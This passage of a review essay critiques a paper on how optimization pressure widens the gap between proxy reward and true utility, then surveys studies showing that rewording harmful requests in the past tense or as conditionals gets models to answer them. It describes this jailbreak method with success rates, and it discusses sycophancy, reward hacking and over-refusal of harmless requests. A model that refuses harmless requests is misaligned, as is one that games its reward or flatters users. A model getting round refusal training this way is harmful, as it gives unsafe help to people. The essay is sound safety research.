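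Setting λ to the same number for every method would not have been enough either. In Gaikwad's later formulas, which treat training as a reweighting towards high scores, the KL divergence D grows with λ at the rate

dD/dλ = λ × Var(s)

where s is the proxy score and Var(s) is how widely it varies under the current weighting. The same increase in λ therefore moves a model further if its proxy scores are more spread out.

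The intercepts have a related problem. All five methods started with the same models, and training with no pressure should leave a model unchanged, so the lines should meet at λ = 0. Instead the intercepts range from 0.02 to 0.11. For one method, the zero-pressure model may not have been the untrained model. Constitutional AI, for instance, could count as "zero pressure" a model that had already trained on its own revised answers. Or the lowest level tested may have been above zero, and the true curves may bend between that level and zero. The methods may also have used proxies with different zero points. Any of these could explain Constitutional AI's low intercept as easily as better training could.

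Chance is a smaller worry, but it matters for the closer comparisons. Suppose the five levels were one unit apart, and Δ varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. With fifteen runs per method, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two slopes would be about 0.011. The difference of 0.04 between RLHF and DPO would far exceed that margin, but the difference of 0.01 between DPO and Constitutional AI would fall within it. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the margin would grow to about 0.027, and even SFT's advantage over DPO could be due to chance.

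Two fairly modest findings hold up. The gap grew with pressure under each method, which doesn't require a common scale because each method is compared only with itself. The gap was also wider on the reworded prompts, though the size of that difference was measured with only one judge and one set of rewordings. The ranking of the methods is a reasonable guess to test in a better experiment, and I would put little weight on it until then.

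### How the experiment left the paper

In the first version of the paper, Gaikwad presents these results as small-scale studies that illustrate an argument, and no version presents them as conclusive. Gaikwad describes the argument as a perspective on recurring failures rather than an impossibility theorem. Much of the early text lists such failures, including reward hacking, sycophancy and drift in labelers' preferences.

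Gaikwad posted a second version on 10 September and a third on 15 September. The third, still the latest in December 2025, has no experiment on language models, only a protocol for a synthetic test with placeholders for the figures. File sizes suggest that Gaikwad removed the experiment in the third version. The first two versions are 375 and 370 kilobytes, and the third is 21. Removing plots would shrink a file by about this much. The second version was probably close to the first.

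The third version also has a different purpose, which is to prove an impossibility theorem about how much feedback a learner needs when that feedback is wrong on some kinds of prompt. Gaikwad gives no reason on the paper's public page for dropping the experiment. Its removal is not a retraction, and the new theorem doesn't depend on the old figures. But the current version no longer contains the results for DPO and Constitutional AI on rephrased prompts, so it can't serve as a source for them.

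The synthetic protocol avoids some of the earlier problems by being much simpler. A toy decision-maker chooses between actions, ignoring a learned score at λ = 0 and following it more strictly as λ grows, so pressure has one definition. A shift in the prompts is also a single number, the share of cases in which the feedback is biased. The test contains no sentences to reword, so its results could not show how a language model responds to a paraphrase.

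Gaikwad's advice for future experiments is more useful. He recommends plotting the average true value and the average proxy value as pressure rises, instead of only the difference between them. If the first version had plotted both for reworded prompts, readers could tell whether the extra 0.18 came from a rising r or a falling U. Gaikwad also recommends using comparisons that reviewers have checked to estimate how common the biased cases are and how strong the bias is.

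No one seems to have repeated the original experiment. The paper's page doesn't link to any code or data, though Gaikwad invites collaborators on larger experiments and benchmark design. An exact repeat is also getting harder because OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, and existing users can start training jobs for only some more months.

An open-weight model would be a better choice for a new attempt. Researchers could run real RLHF on it, along with the other four methods, and measure how far each run moved the model from its starting point. They could also publish the rewordings and report the proxy reward and the judge's score separately for each method, which would show whether DPO and Constitutional AI do better than RLHF when the wording changes.

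## Does the theory of the gap explain the result?

The argument behind Gaikwad's experiment could be sound even though the experiment is weak. The first version of the paper treats training as reweighting the answers a model might give. This explains well how optimization pressure can widen the gap, but it gives no reason to expect a wider gap on reworded prompts. The revised version uses a different model and comes closer to explaining why the gap would be wider there, but it needs an extra assumption about where feedback is unreliable.

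### Training as a reweighting of answers

Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x. Gaikwad's first model assumes that tuning multiplies each probability by a factor that rises with the proxy reward:

π_λ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(λ·r(x, y)) ÷ Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, and as λ grows, the highest-scoring answers take a larger share of the probability. This reweighting is called an exponential tilt.

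The tilt is the exact solution to the problem that RLHF trainers set, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, here the KL divergence from π₀ divided by λ. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. For any set of answer probabilities q, the reward minus the penalty equals

(log Z − KL(q‖π_λ)) ÷ λ

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best q is π_λ. Physicists call this formula the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

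A small increase in λ changes the probability of each answer at the rate π_λ(y|x) × (r − r̄), where r̄ is the current average reward for that prompt. Answers that score above average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Multiplying each change by that answer's r − U and adding them up gives the rate at which the gap changes:

dΔ/dλ = Cov(r − U, r)

The covariance is positive if the answers with high scores tend to be the overrated ones. With many prompts, the rate is the average of the covariances within each prompt.

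Suppose someone asks an assistant for feedback on a cover letter, and the starting model is equally likely to give any of three answers. A helpful critique has r = 0.9 and U = 0.9. Warm praise that misses the letter's main fault has r = 1.0 and U = 0.2. A curt but accurate list of corrections has r = 0.4 and U = 0.7.

| Pressure λ | Critique | Praise | Curt list | Average r | Average U | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
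| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.767 | 0.600 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 37% | 41% | 22% | 0.829 | 0.570 | 0.259 |
| 5 | 37% | 60% | 3% | 0.945 | 0.471 | 0.474 |
| 20 | 12% | 88% | 0% | 0.988 | 0.283 | 0.705 |
| No limit | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.800 |

The praise scores only slightly higher than the critique, but with enough optimization the model gives only the praise. The proxy reward rises at every step while the answers get worse.

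### When pressure widens the gap

The gap doesn't have to grow. Let b be the slope of the best-fitting line for U against r, which shows how much better an answer tends to be when its score is one point higher. The covariance identity then becomes

dΔ/dλ = Var(r) × (1 − b)

If b is negative, as in the cover-letter example, pressure widens the gap and makes the answers worse. If b is between 0 and 1, the gap widens but the answers improve. If b is above 1, the gap falls. For example, a cautious reward model might score a bad answer 0.6 and a good one 0.7 when their true utilities are 0.3 and 0.9. The average gap is 0.05 when both answers are equally likely, and it falls towards −0.2 as pressure makes the good answer more likely.

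The sign of b matters more than whether b is above 1. Doubling every proxy score halves b, so a change of units can turn a shrinking gap into a growing one, but it doesn't affect whether the answers are improving or worsening.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested the direction of the effect with real reward models. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer or disputed the model's first reply, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. They then sampled several answers per question from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. As they took more samples, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score and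 fell on the others.

This supports the covariance account, and it also shows that pressure can make answers better or worse depending on the prompt. The direction can even reverse on a single prompt. Shapira and colleagues give the exact change from the starting model for any measured feature of an answer. Applied to the gap, it is

Δ(λ) − Δ(0) = Cov₀(r − U, exp(λr)) ÷ Z

where Cov₀ is the covariance under the starting model. At high pressure, the exponential gives enormous weight to a few answers with extreme scores. If those are overrated, the gap can start to grow after shrinking at low pressure.

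### Where DPO and Constitutional AI fit

Gaikwad treats DPO as locally equivalent to the tilt, meaning that it has the same effect if the model stays close to its starting point. DPO and RLHF would then produce the same answers and the same gap if they used the same reward and the same λ, so the theory gives no reason for DPO to do better. The lower slope that Gaikwad measured for DPO must come from something else, such as a different reward or a different scale of pressure.

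The equivalence also requires a model that can represent the reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the tilted model if some setting of the model's parameters matches the true reward. Otherwise DPO can fail even when the preference data is unlimited and accurate and the trained model stays very close to the starting model. In the paper's example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single parameter that can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. Most of the training comparisons are between the first and third answers, so DPO raises the probability of the first answer and thereby lowers that of the second, which is the best. The average true reward falls below that of the starting model.

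For Constitutional AI, Gaikwad assumes that written principles make r − U smaller on the points they target. If a principle against empty praise lowered the praise's score in the cover-letter example from 1.0 to 0.6, high pressure would favor the critique and the gap would tend to zero.

But a smaller error doesn't always mean a smaller slope. If one answer has r = 1.0 and U = 0.5, and an equally likely one has r = 0.5 and U = 0, the proxy overrates both by 0.5, so the gap stays at 0.5 whatever the pressure. If a principle corrects the second score to 0, the gap at λ = 0 halves to 0.25, but it climbs back towards 0.5 as pressure rises, because pressure eliminates the second answer with or without the correction and leaves the first, which is still overrated by 0.5.

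Gaikwad's model doesn't predict whether a correction learned on one wording applies to another, which is the important question for reworded prompts. The targeted points are an input to the model, so if they include the reworded prompts, Constitutional AI narrows the gap on those prompts by assumption.

### The instability bound and the trilemma

Because r and U are both between 0 and 1, Δ can never exceed 1. Under the tilt, it approaches the average r − U of the highest-scoring answers. Its growth therefore has to slow eventually, so the straight lines Gaikwad fitted to the experiment can't continue at high pressure.

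The first version's main result, an instability bound, has this form:

Δ(λ) ≥ Δ(0) + aλ − cλ²

Here a is the covariance at λ = 0, and c is a constant large enough to allow for the curve bending away from its initial slope. If a is positive, the bound guarantees some growth at low pressure, but at high pressure the squared term dominates and the bound no longer guarantees any.

In the cover-letter example, a is about 0.099, and the smallest c for which the bound holds is about 0.0078. The bound peaks near λ = 6 and drops below zero near λ = 14. At λ = 20 the actual gap is 0.70, but the bound guarantees only that it is above about −1, which was true from the start.

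The bound is informative only when optimization is weak, so it can't show how much harm strong optimization does. This weakens the case for what Gaikwad calls the alignment trilemma, a three-way trade-off between optimizing strongly, capturing what people value, and generalizing to new situations. The trilemma may still be a useful rule of thumb, since a flawed proxy can do a lot of damage when optimization is strong. But in the same model, the highest-scoring answer can be a good one, in which case strong optimization does no harm.

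*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* has a bound that does hold at high pressure. In it, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) limit the gain in true reward to

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of preference comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more pressure can't raise the ceiling, and it risks exploiting errors in the proxy. More comparisons raise the ceiling, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the ceiling by about 40%.

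Aouad and colleagues tested this pattern with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, and the predicted curve accounted for 97–99% of the variation in results. The bound applies to true reward rather than Δ, but it suggests that developers can use stronger optimization if they collect enough data, which is a milder conclusion than a trilemma.

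### Why the shift bound doesn't predict a rise

Gaikwad's treatment of reworded prompts rests on another bound:

Δ_T ≥ Δ_S − cW₁

Δ_S is the gap on the training prompts, Δ_T is the gap on the test prompts, and c is a new constant. W₁, the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance, measures how far apart the two sets of prompts are. If each set were a pile of earth, W₁ would be the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves.

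The W₁ term in the bound has a minus sign, so the guaranteed minimum gap falls as the test prompts become less familiar and W₁ grows. Predicting a rise in the gap would require a plus sign. The bound as written allows the gap to grow or shrink.

The full result has two sides. Let g(x) be the average r − U on prompt x, and suppose that g changes by no more than c for each unit of distance between prompts. Then

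Δ_S − cW₁ ≤ Δ_T ≤ Δ_S + cW₁

If the gap is 0.16 on familiar prompts and cW₁ is 0.20, the gap on reworded prompts lies between −0.04 and 0.36. This range allows a rise of 0.18, as in the experiment, but also a fall of 0.18. There is also no independent estimate of c. A tester who observes a rise of 0.18 can work out how large c must be, but that fits the theory to the result.

A rise does follow if g(x′) is always higher for a rewording x′ than for its original x, but that assumes the result. A more interesting assumption is that the reward model's scores are noisier on unfamiliar wordings. Suppose r = U + e, where e is a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to U. At low pressure, the covariance identity then gives

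dΔ/dλ = Var(e)

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on familiar prompts and 0.3 on reworded ones, the gap initially grows by 0.01 per unit of pressure on the first and 0.09 on the second. Selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score, which are more common where the scores are noisy. If this explanation is right, the gaps on familiar and reworded prompts should be equal at zero pressure and move apart as pressure rises. Gaikwad didn't report the reworded gap at each level of pressure, so the experiment can't test this prediction.

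A deeper problem is that trainers optimize the model's answers only on the training prompts, while the tilt formula applies to every prompt x, as if they had optimized on the reworded prompts too. The formula does fit a system that samples several answers to each incoming prompt and returns the highest-scoring one, because that system uses r to score answers to the user's own wording. For an ordinary tuned model, the formula doesn't account for the trained behaviour failing to carry over to new wordings.

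*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives error bounds for RLHF that include some of what the ideal tilt leaves out. One term covers the limited sample of prompts and answers, and another covers the mismatch between the answers used to train the reward model and those the tuned model writes. A third covers clipping the estimated KL penalty, which is done to keep training stable.

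Another approach is to measure generalization directly. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) represent what a developer wants as a large collection of requirements, each with its own test examples, score and pass mark. They train on some of the requirements and define the "mis-alignment gap" as the average violation across the whole collection minus the average violation on the training requirements. Their simplest method estimates this gap to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, from 3,506 newly drawn requirements and about 70,000 examples.

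A family of rewordings could be one such requirement. The estimate would then need no assumption about how smoothly g varies, but it would cover only the kinds of rewording in the collection. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also point out that a small gap alone doesn't show that a model behaves well, because the model could do equally badly on the training requirements and the new ones.

### The revised version: unreliable feedback on some prompts

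In the revised version, Gaikwad replaces the instability and shift bounds with the impossibility theorem about unreliable feedback. Gaikwad also redefines Δ, previously the difference between r and U, as the shortfall in true utility compared with the best available policy.

The argument compares two possible worlds. In both, a share α of prompts has unreliable feedback, but the worlds differ in which answers to those prompts are truly better. A label on an affected prompt favours a particular answer with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other (55% and 45% if ε = 0.05). Labels on all other prompts look the same in both worlds, so they don't help the learner tell which world it is in.

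Each label on an affected prompt contributes a small amount of evidence:

κ(ε) = 4ε × artanh(2ε) ≈ 8ε²

After n labels, about nα of them are on affected prompts, so the total evidence is at most nακ(ε) on average. A standard inequality then puts the chance of choosing the wrong world at no less than ¼ × exp(−nακ(ε)) if the two worlds were equally likely to begin with. If a wrong choice costs at least γ in true utility, the expected loss satisfies

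Δₙ ≥ (γ/4) × exp(−nακ(ε))

With α = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and n = 10,000, κ is about 0.0201, the total evidence is about 2.01, and the loss is at least 0.034γ. The two worlds differ on only 1% of prompts, so with utilities between 0 and 1, γ can't exceed 0.01 when averaged over all prompts. The guaranteed loss is then at most 0.00034. The real loss could be larger, but this bound alone can't explain an effect as large as the one in the experiment.

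The bound also shrinks quickly as labels accumulate, from about 0.20γ at 1,000 labels to about 0.00001γ at 50,000. It limits what a learner can do with a fixed number of labels, but it doesn't show that the gap is permanent.

The loss would be permanent only if the labels looked identical in both worlds. Then κ would be zero, and more labels wouldn't help. Gaikwad calls the feedback biased, but in this model it still carries a weak signal about the truth, and a larger ε makes that signal easier to detect. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) derives a lower bound that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. It treats feedback as a channel with a fixed capacity for carrying information about what people value. If that capacity is too low, more labels of the same kind can't make up for it.

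### Does the calibration oracle make a difference?

Gaikwad claims that an ordinary learner needs exponentially many labels, and that a "calibration oracle" removes this barrier by identifying the prompts on which feedback is unreliable. The learner can then focus its queries on those prompts. With the oracle, it needs on the order of 1/(αε²) queries.

The two bounds don't support this contrast. To bring the loss below a target η, the lower bound requires at least

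n = log(γ/4η) ÷ (ακ(ε)) ≈ log(γ/4η) ÷ (8αε²)

This also scales as 1/(αε²). The exponential in the theorem describes how fast the bound falls as n grows, and has been mistaken for the number of labels required. With the oracle, Gaikwad's upper bound on the number needed is

Q = log(γ/η) ÷ (2αε²)

For a target of 0.01γ, with the same α and ε as before, the lower bound implies that a learner without the oracle needs at least about 16,000 prompts, and the upper bound guarantees that a learner with the oracle succeeds after about 92,000. These bounds would prove that the oracle helps only if the first number were larger than the second.

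The lower bound applies to both learners. Its proof allows a learner to see each prompt before deciding whether to request a label, and relies only on the fact that at most a share α of incoming prompts is affected. Both conditions also hold for a learner with an oracle.

An oracle could still save a lot of labeling. Of the 92,000 prompts, the learner would need labels for only the 920 or so that the oracle flagged. That is valuable if prompts are cheap and expert labels are expensive. An oracle might also help a learner that doesn't know which prompts are affected. If the labels on unaffected prompts split evenly, a simple vote over all the labels would need about 9.2 million to reach the same target. But a cleverer method might need far fewer, and Gaikwad's theorem doesn't rule out such a method.

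### Reworded prompts as a larger share of affected prompts

The revised model can account for rewording. Feedback might be unreliable on 1% of the kinds of prompt that trainers use, but on 5% of reworded ones. However, simply raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 in the formula unexpectedly lowers the bound at 10,000 labels from 0.034γ to about 0.00001γ. The formula assumes that the labels come from the same mix of prompts as the test, so a larger α also gives the learner more evidence about the affected prompts.

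Rewording changes the test prompts but not the labels already collected, so the learner's chance of choosing the wrong world is still at least 0.034. A wrong choice now affects five times as many prompts. If the loss per affected prompt is the same as before, the expected loss is at least 0.17γ, where γ is the loss from a wrong choice on the familiar mix. This assumes that the affected prompts in both mixes depend on the same unknown preference, so that a learner who is wrong about one group is wrong about the other.

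The theory therefore predicts only that a model will do worse on reworded prompts if they fall more often than the originals where its feedback was unreliable, and that the guaranteed part of this loss will shrink with more labels. Gaikwad does not estimate how often either set of prompts falls there for a language model, so the prediction remains untested.

The theory also suggests collecting labels on reworded prompts as a remedy. If 5% of the labelled prompts were affected too, the minimum loss after 10,000 labels would fall from 0.17γ to less than 0.0001γ. A low minimum doesn't guarantee a low loss, but the upper bound for a learner with the oracle would also fall, from about 3.0γ to 0.4γ.

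## Requests reworded in tense and grammatical mood

Gaikwad's revised theory doesn't identify which rewordings lead to worse answers. Two studies tested grammatical rewordings by changing the tense or sentence type of harmful requests and counting the unsafe answers. The second also examined the models' internal activity and training data to find out why grammar affected the answers.

### Questions about the past

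In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used the same 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests as Addepalli and colleagues. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each request 20 times as a question about the past. A harmless request such as "Write a guide to repotting an orchid" would become "How did people repot orchids?" The model under test answered each rewording and was counted as failing on a request if any of its 20 answers was unsafe. GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B judged the answers against the original request, and a rule-based check gave a third score.

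| Model | Original, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 70B judge | Past tense, rule-based judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 61% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 32% | 11% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 77% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 82% | 56% |

All three judges showed a rise for every model, but their estimates of its size differed. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimates range from 25% to 61%. The Llama-3 70B judge gave the lowest figures, probably because its instructions required an unsafe answer to contain specific harmful details. The rule-based judge looks the least reliable, since it flagged 13% of the original requests to GPT-4o, while the other two flagged 1%.

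A worst-of-20 score also magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, a model that never gives an unsafe answer will still appear to fail on about a third of requests after 20 tries. GPT-4 probably made fewer mistakes. It flagged only 5 of the 100 requests when Claude answered 20 future-tense versions of each, so even if all five were mistakes, its error rate on those answers was about 0.3%. Most of those answers were presumably refusals, though, which are easier to score than general accounts of how people once did something harmful.

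Llama-3 8B's low rates may be due to its system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) rather than better training. Its system prompt stressed safety, while the other models ran with their default prompts.

The number of attempts explains little of the rise in unsafe answers. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 57% of requests on the first past-tense attempt, compared with 1% for the original requests. Addepalli and colleagues found that repeating the original requests unchanged rarely produces an unsafe answer.

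The rise from 57% at one attempt to 88% at twenty also shows that the risk varied between requests, as in Heverin's study. If every request had an independent 57% chance of getting an unsafe answer on each attempt, about 1 in 20 million would go through all 20 attempts without one, but 12 of the 100 did. Both figures would fit a simple pattern in which 12 requests never get an unsafe answer and 88 get one about 65% of the time. The real pattern was probably more gradual, because many models' failure rates kept climbing until around the tenth attempt. The 12 remaining requests may also get unsafe answers if tried more often. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to all 50 requests from another test set within 100 attempts each.

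Rewording a request in the past tense worked best when it asked for general knowledge. Most models complied at least once with nearly every request about hacking, fraud or economic harm. They complied less often with requests for harassment, disinformation or sexual content, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that these contain more words that reveal the harm. Models also tended to refuse very specific requests, such as one for a poem praising a particular event.

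The result for hacking looks like the opposite of Heverin's, in which requests for malware code never succeeded. One possible reason is that Heverin's rewordings were still requests for code, whereas a question about what people did in the past is a request for an explanation. The judges partly guard against this by checking whether the answer serves the original request, but part of the past-tense effect may still come from requesting something slightly different.

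Rewording requests in the future tense was less effective than rewording them in the past tense for every model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain a larger number of harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that the models may treat questions about history as less harmful.

The o1 results fit the second explanation. These models reason at length before they answer. In summaries of their reasoning, they recognized that a past-tense request might be harmful, but often answered because the request was historical. The answers tended to be less useful for doing harm, with general information instead of a detailed recipe, which may be why the two model judges differ by about 30 points. An input filter in front of the o1 models was also sensitive to wording, blocking 78% of the original requests but only 27% of the past-tense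 ones.

The weakness persisted in the next generation of models. In a joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) ran about 20 kinds of jailbreak on 60 questions and found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were generally robust, but most vulnerable to requests reworded in the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted these requests better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied much more consistently. OpenAI described these differences without giving a separate rate for past-tense questions. Its staff also found that the automatic grader made many mistakes, especially on the Claude models, which often declined by redirecting the user rather than refusing outright.

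Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date. They are still useful because such a simple rewording isolates something the models had failed to learn from refusal training.

### Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests

If the problem is that refusal training lacked past-tense requests, adding them should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a short refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed in varying amounts of ordinary conversation to keep the model from refusing everything. Every mix had the same 394 refusals, so a mix with 2% refusals had about 19,300 ordinary conversations, and a mix with 30% had about 900.

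| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense requests with an unsafe answer | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The unsafe-answer rates use the GPT-4 judge and 20 attempts per request. The 2% mix looks worthwhile because it cut failures by two-thirds and raised over-refusal by three percentage points. Eliminating the remaining failures raised over-refusal to 22%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off.

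The over-refusal figures come from 100 harmless requests on subjects close to the harmful ones. They don't measure how often the model refused harmless questions about the past, such as how medieval armies took castles. Refusing such questions is the mistake this training seems most likely to cause.

The test also covers only present and past tense. The same model reworded the requests for training and testing, using the same instructions, so the test requests were new but their style was familiar from training. The fine-tuned model's success shows that refusals learned in the past tense carry over to new subjects, but not whether they carry over to a third wording, such as the future tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could have tested this with the future-tense rewordings they already had.

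Models that refuse a harmful request can fail to refuse it when it is reworded in the past tense. "Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" attributes this failure to distribution shift, because past-tense requests are unlike the refusal examples in the fine-tuning data. That alone doesn't explain why refusal training in English carries over to other languages. The paper hypothesizes that a model represents the same idea similarly in two languages, but represents different tenses differently.

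### Separating mood from tense

Turning a command into a question about the past changes both its tense and its grammatical mood, which marks a sentence as a command, question, statement or condition. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues tested the two changes separately in *Mood Matters* (August 2026).

Klerings and colleagues began with the same 100 harmful requests, all phrased as commands, and 100 harmless ones on related subjects. Llama-3.3 70B rewrote each request in seven other forms: a statement, a conditional, a noun phrase, an active question in the present, past or future tense, and a passive question. For example, "How is an orchid repotted?" is a passive question, and "the repotting of an orchid" is a noun phrase. They checked samples of the rewordings by hand.

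The study tested 16 open-weight models from eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and sampled ten answers to each prompt. A request counted as failed if the judge, a model called WildGuard, marked at least one answer as both compliant and harmful. WildGuard's labels matched a human's on 91.7% of 120 checked answers. In nine of the ten disagreements, the human labeled the answer compliant and WildGuard labeled it a refusal, so the true failure rates may be somewhat higher than the published ones.

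All 16 models failed most often on requests in the conditional. The difference from their failure rate on commands ranged from 15 percentage points for Tulu-3 70B to 71 for Apertus 8B. Picking the weakest of seven forms after seeing the results would normally exaggerate this difference, but selection can't account for much of it because the same form was weakest for every model. Larger models weren't reliably safer, since the larger model had the bigger difference in three of the eight families.

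Models did not refuse conditional requests more reliably than other forms. This also counts against the explanation that the future-tense results arose because training data contained many harmful requests about hypothetical events. However, the two studies tested mostly different models, and the closed models' training data isn't public.

Klerings and colleagues found more failures with present-tense questions than with commands, and still more with past-tense questions. The counts below are for Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model that they studied in more detail, with one answer per request.

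| Form of the request | Harmful answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Command | 0 |
| Statement | 2 |
| Passive question | 10 |
| Present-tense question | 11 |
| Future-tense question | 12 |
| Past-tense question | 17 |
| Noun phrase | 21 |
| Conditional | 24 |

For this model, most of the past-tense effect comes from phrasing the request as a question, whatever the tense. Past-tense questions produced six more failures than present-tense ones, and that difference could partly be chance.

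Gemma refused harmful requests phrased as statements almost as reliably as those phrased as commands. This doesn't fit Klerings and colleagues' description of the problem as a failure to refuse harmful requests in anything but the imperative, the grammatical form of a command. They suggest that a statement of what the user wants makes the intention as plain as a command does. If so, the models may be responding partly to how openly someone asks for help with a harmful act, and less to grammar. A conditional or a question about other people leaves the user's own intention unstated. A model isn't necessarily wrong to take stated intentions into account, unless it then gives dangerous instructions.

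Two existing defences helped only partly. Training a model to return to a refusal even after it has begun a harmful answer cut the largest difference between forms from 25 to 19 points in Gemma-2 9B. The other defence, circuit breakers, scrambles a model's internal activity when it detects harmful content. Harmful requests phrased as commands reliably triggered it, while those in other forms mostly led to ordinary refusals. Models with circuit breakers also refused more of the harmless requests.

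### Whether the models still detect harm

A model might answer a reworded request because it no longer detects the harm, or because it detects it but doesn't refuse. Klerings and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They averaged the activity for harmful commands and for harmless ones, then classified each new prompt by which average its activity resembled more. They built the probe from 70% of the commands and tested it on the remaining requests in all eight forms.

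In the three models that Klerings and colleagues feature, the probe was right about 70% of the time whatever the form of the request, compared with 50% by chance. The rate of unsafe answers varied widely across the same forms, so they conclude that the models still recognised the harm and that some other signal was interfering with refusal.

That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the evidence supports. A probe that is wrong three times in ten could miss a moderate weakening of the harm signal. Its accuracy is also averaged over all the prompts, and the signal might have been weakest in the requests that drew unsafe answers.

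Other work gives some support. *HARC* (2026) found that Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B represent harmfulness and refusal along partly separate internal directions, and found the same structure across five model families. In the Llama model, the two directions diverged most in the late layers. *HARC* hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present. The o1 summaries show a similar separation in words, since they mention a possible harm and the model then answered anyway.

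### A feature for commands that affects refusal

Klerings and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to find the interfering signal. In this method, researchers change one part of a model's internal activity while keeping the prompt the same, and see whether the output changes.

The method builds on work by Arditi and colleagues on how chat models refuse. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers called the residual stream. In many open models, one direction in the residual stream controls refusal. Strengthening the signal along that direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it stops the model from refusing harmful ones.

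Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, worked backwards from that direction. Let R be the amount of activity along it at layer 15 of Gemma-2 2B. The gradient ∇R shows which small changes in an earlier layer would raise R fastest. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a layer's activity into simpler parts, supplies a long list of features, each with its own direction dᵢ and often a recognisable meaning. The score

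RGᵢ = dᵢ · ∇R

estimates how much strengthening feature i would raise R. When someone asked for a strategy for hugging a person, for instance, the highest-scoring feature responded to sexual content. Gemma normally answered this request, but it refused once Lee and colleagues strengthened that feature.

Klerings and colleagues looked for features that respond to sentence form. They scored features on harmful conditional requests that Gemma had answered, because these requests lie close to the boundary between answering and refusing. They then used collections of ordinary sentences to find which high-scoring features were more active in commands than in conditionals, and picked the most promising by reading their automatically written labels. The strongest feature, in layer 5, has a label that mentions imperative verbs and commands.

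Across the seven other forms, Gemma had given 97 harmful answers. Strengthening the command feature turned all 97 into refusals. Strengthening randomly chosen features by the same amount turned an average of 18% into refusals, so disturbing the model causes some refusals by itself, but far fewer.

Weakening the feature had less effect. It suppressed refusal in 23% of the harmful commands, but most of those replies were harmless, and only 8% of the commands led to harmful compliance. In one harmless reply, Gemma was asked to defend killing people over fifty and wrote an essay on how much the world would lose without them.

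Strengthening the feature also made Gemma refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless requests it had answered, depending on the form, and weakening it made Gemma answer 9 of the 25 harmless commands it had wrongly refused. These harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Three other models almost never refused 60 everyday commands from another dataset, so a command without some sign of harm isn't enough to cause a refusal. Klerings and colleagues compare the mechanism to a soft AND-gate, in which refusal becomes likely when a command and a harmful subject occur together.

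These results show that a feature related to commands can change whether the model refuses, but they are weaker evidence of how much it does so in normal use. Klerings and colleagues added 1.5 times the feature's maximum activity at every token of the prompt, a stronger and more uniform signal than an ordinary command would produce. They also chose the feature for its high influence on R but compared it with random features. A fairer control would use features with equally high influence on R and no connection to grammar. The hugging example suggests that many of these would cause refusals too.

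The labels raise another doubt. Other features that caused refusals respond to phrases with "how to", or to requests for information and suggestions. The labels in Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B mention instructions or guidance. All of these features could be responding to the user's request for instructions, which is part of the prompt's meaning. The results for statements also support this reading. Klerings and colleagues warn that the labels are only rough summaries, and they rely mainly on what happens when they change a feature.

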